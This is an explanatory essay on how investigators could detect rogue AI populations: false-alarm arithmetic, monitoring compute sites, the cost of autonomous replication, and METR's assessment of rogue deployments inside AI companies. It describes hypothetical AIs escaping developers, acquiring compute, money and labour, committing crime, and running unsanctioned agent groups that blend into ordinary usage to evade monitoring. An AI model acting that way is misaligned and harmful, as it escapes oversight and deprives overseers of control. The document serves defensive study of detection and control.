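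*Signals in the Noise* (2026) considers how investigators could use public information to detect a loss of control over AI. In one of its two main cases, an agent escapes its developer and gathers resources, which may include computing power, labour, money, energy and buildings. Each resource could leave its own trace, so an investigator who compares several kinds of record has a better chance of detecting the agent than one who looks only at chips. In the other case, an AI has compromised the institution using it, as in Hubinger's scenarios. The paper also allows for mixtures of the two, such as an authorised system that begins to acquire resources outside its organisation.

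### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose the world's cloud providers have a million business accounts, and ten of those accounts are running a dangerous project. A detector flags 99% of the dangerous accounts and 1% of the harmless ones. It will catch about ten dangerous accounts and wrongly flag about 10,000 others, so only about one flag in a thousand will be correct.

In general, the share of alarms that are real is

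*rs* / (*rs* + (1 − *r*)*f*)

where *r* is the share of accounts that are dangerous, *s* is the share of dangerous accounts the detector flags and *f* is the share of harmless accounts it flags. Raising *s* from 99% to 100% makes almost no difference in this example. Reducing *f* helps a great deal, as does looking in a place where dangerous accounts are more common.

| Dangerous accounts in a million | Real alarms if *f* is 1% | Real alarms if *f* is 0.01% |
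|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 9% |
| 100 | 1% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 91% |

A second test can reduce the false alarms. If it is as accurate as the first and its mistakes are independent, about 100 of the 10,000 harmless accounts will fail both, and one alarm in eleven will be real. But two tests for unusually heavy use will mostly make the same mistakes. A provider would gain more by combining its usage records with a different kind of evidence, such as a complaint from a victim.

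Handling the alarms also takes work. If each of the 10,000 took an investigator a day, the job would occupy about 45 people for a year. A provider that suspended every flagged account instead would cut off a thousand honest customers for each dangerous one. AI reviewers could greatly reduce the work of the initial check, so the number of alarms is a weaker objection than it was a few years ago. Someone still has to decide what to do about the unclear cases, and customers may object to the inspection.

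The example assumes that a detector this accurate exists. Nobody has a large collection of confirmed rogue populations to train or test one on, so its error rates would be uncertain. Investigators could test it on staged cases, but a real case might look different.

### Watching a few large sites or watching everyone

False alarms are much less of a problem if inspectors concentrate on large sites. Suppose there are 500 large sites and one hosts a dangerous project. The same detector would raise about six alarms, one of them real, and inspectors could visit all six sites. If the detector failed entirely, they could still inspect all 500 in turn.

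This approach is practical because AI computing power is concentrated in a few companies and countries. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The American government could therefore reach most of the world's chips under its own laws, and the two countries together could reach about four-fifths.

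The 29% outside the five companies was about 4.6 million H100-equivalents, enough for 460 workforces of 10,000. That share has been shrinking, but the amount of computing power it represents has been growing. If the total grew 3.3-fold a year between early 2024 and the end of 2025, that amount grew about sixfold.

Growth also makes it hard to define a large site. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when the record was 80,000 H100-equivalents. The record later reached about 700,000, at a $35 billion site that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana. A rule that covered every site above a fixed number of chips would cover more sites each year and lose some of its advantage over monitoring everyone. If the government instead raised the threshold in line with the largest sites, it would allow larger and larger AI workforces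 to go unexamined.

Inspectors who watch sites also learn little about the customers using them. A workforce of 10,000 would take up only one seventieth of the Indiana site, and inspectors could confirm the site's size and owner without learning anything about that workforce. To find it, they would need the operator's account records or some view of the work itself, which brings back the problem of false alarms.

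Watching everyone would mean collecting records on universities, hospitals, small companies and people with a few chips at home. It could in principle find a workforce of 100, but almost all the activity it recorded would be harmless. It makes most sense for containing a dangerous model that has already escaped, which is the case Barnett has in mind. For a danger that needs a million chips, watching a few companies would work nearly as well and intrude far less on privacy.

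### Whether rogue AIs could become numerous

The workforce discussed so far is given its chips, but a rogue population would have to get its own. Researchers have studied this problem under the name "autonomous replication and adaptation". *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) defines it as an AI's ability to make money, use money or other resources to obtain more computing power, and install itself on new systems and improve itself there, all without help. The definition doesn't require the AI to escape from its developer, because someone else might steal or leak the weights. The paper's concern is that once many copies are running outside human control, it is much harder to set a limit on the harm they could do.

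In 2024, METR examined whether a rogue AI population could become large. It found no single obstacle that would certainly stop sufficiently capable AIs from reaching thousands or even millions of human-equivalents. A combination of obstacles might still stop them, so the finding is not a forecast that they would reach that size.

The cost of computing helps explain why METR couldn't rule out such numbers. At the median rate of 70 H100-equivalents per thousand workers, a million human-equivalent workers would need 70,000, or about one in 230 of those running at the end of 2025. Renting them would cost about $1.1 billion a year, so each worker would have to earn only about $1,100 a year to pay for its chips. Under estimates based on the brain, a million workers would instead need 4 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's total, and each would have to earn about $64,000 a year.

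| Basis | Chips for a million workers | Share of chips running at the end of 2025 | Rent per worker per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's median | 70,000 | 0.4% | $1,100 |
| Brain-based | 4 million | 25% | $64,000 |

Competition would make even the lower figure harder to earn. If a model can do a job for $1,100 a year, legitimate companies can offer the same model to the same customers, with contracts and legal recourse if the work is bad. The price will then fall close to the cost of the chips, leaving little profit to fund growth. Rogue AIs might turn to crime instead, which pays better, but victims report it.

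A large population would also have to start small. One that began with 100 H100-equivalents and doubled every month would reach 10,000 in under seven months and a million in a little over thirteen. For the first half of that time, it would be too small to notice in any national total. At a million, it would need $16 billion a year, as much as OpenAI reportedly spent in 2025. The most useful time to find it is between those two points, when it is large enough to leave clear records but not yet hard to remove.

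METR nevertheless gave rogue replication lower priority than other dangers. The argument for this is that a model able to sustain a rogue population would probably also be dangerous in easier ways. Criminals and governments could use the same model with their existing money and computers. Copies working inside an AI company would have far more chips nearby than a rogue population could afford, and might influence how the company trained its next model. A rogue population matters most if it can do something that criminals, governments and copies inside AI companies could not.

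### Shut out and falling behind

One objection is that rogue AIs would have access to very few chips compared with everyone else. Most of the supply belongs to a handful of companies with strong reasons to refuse them. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. A rogue population with 10,000 H100-equivalents would have had about 1/174 of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025. If OpenAI kept growing at a similar rate for three years, the population would need 640,000 H100-equivalents to maintain that ratio, which would cost about $10 billion a year to rent. If it stayed at 10,000, it would have about 1/11,000 of OpenAI's computing power.

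AIs that fell so far behind would also struggle to improve themselves as fast as the leading companies improved their models, since research on better algorithms takes computation. Defenders would have better models and more of them, so rogue AIs that were dangerous one year might be little more than a nuisance the next.

The objection is weaker where developers publish their models. A rogue population could stay within a year of the leaders without doing its own research, by switching to the newest open model. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open model lagged by 6 to 7 months in cybersecurity. The population would still be short of chips, but that matters less for a design-type catastrophe.

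Rogue AIs could also cause trouble without keeping up with the rest of the AI economy. If governments agreed to slow AI development because it had become too dangerous, companies would comply but a rogue population wouldn't. Its relative position would improve for as long as the slowdown lasted, and some governments might refuse to take part for that reason. Authorities have rarely eliminated hacker networks completely, even with large resources, so they might have to plan for some rogue AIs surviving.

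The scarcity of computing power is another reason to doubt that rogue AIs could take many chips unnoticed. Epoch reports that demand from the leading companies made computing power scarce in 2026 and raised the hourly price of chips by about 30%. When operators can sell nearly all their capacity, stealing some of it delays a paying customer's work or leaves a gap in the accounts. Anthropic was willing to pay up to $15 billion a year for xAI's older Colossus data centre and part of a newer one, and buyers who pay that much check that they receive the capacity they paid for.

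This argument is strongest for thefts of thousands of chips. A hundred H100-equivalents would be a small error in a large provider's accounts, though a disaster for a small company that had to pay for them. The argument also depends on chips staying scarce. AI companies' share prices fell sharply in late 2026, and if demand for chips dropped as well, unused capacity would cost its owners less and they would have less reason to look for it.

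### Rogue deployments inside AI companies

A rogue population inside an AI company would not need to earn money or rent anything. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, examines whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored them.

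METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust against the companies' efforts to find and stop them. METR expected this to change considerably within months as models improved, and it tentatively planned a second assessment for late 2026. The models it studied came before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so its finding about robustness may already be out of date.

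The study also relied on the companies' goodwill. Any of them could have withdrawn without the public knowing, and they could remove private information from the report, although METR says these removals took out nothing important to its conclusions. METR admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

Total computing power is the least useful sign of a rogue population inside an AI company. A group of agents using 100 H100-equivalents would have taken up about 0.006% of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025, and a group using 10,000 would have taken up 0.6%. Use on that scale would blend into the company's ordinary experiments. Only the company can see which agents are running, who started them and what they are doing, and tests have found gaps in this kind of monitoring.
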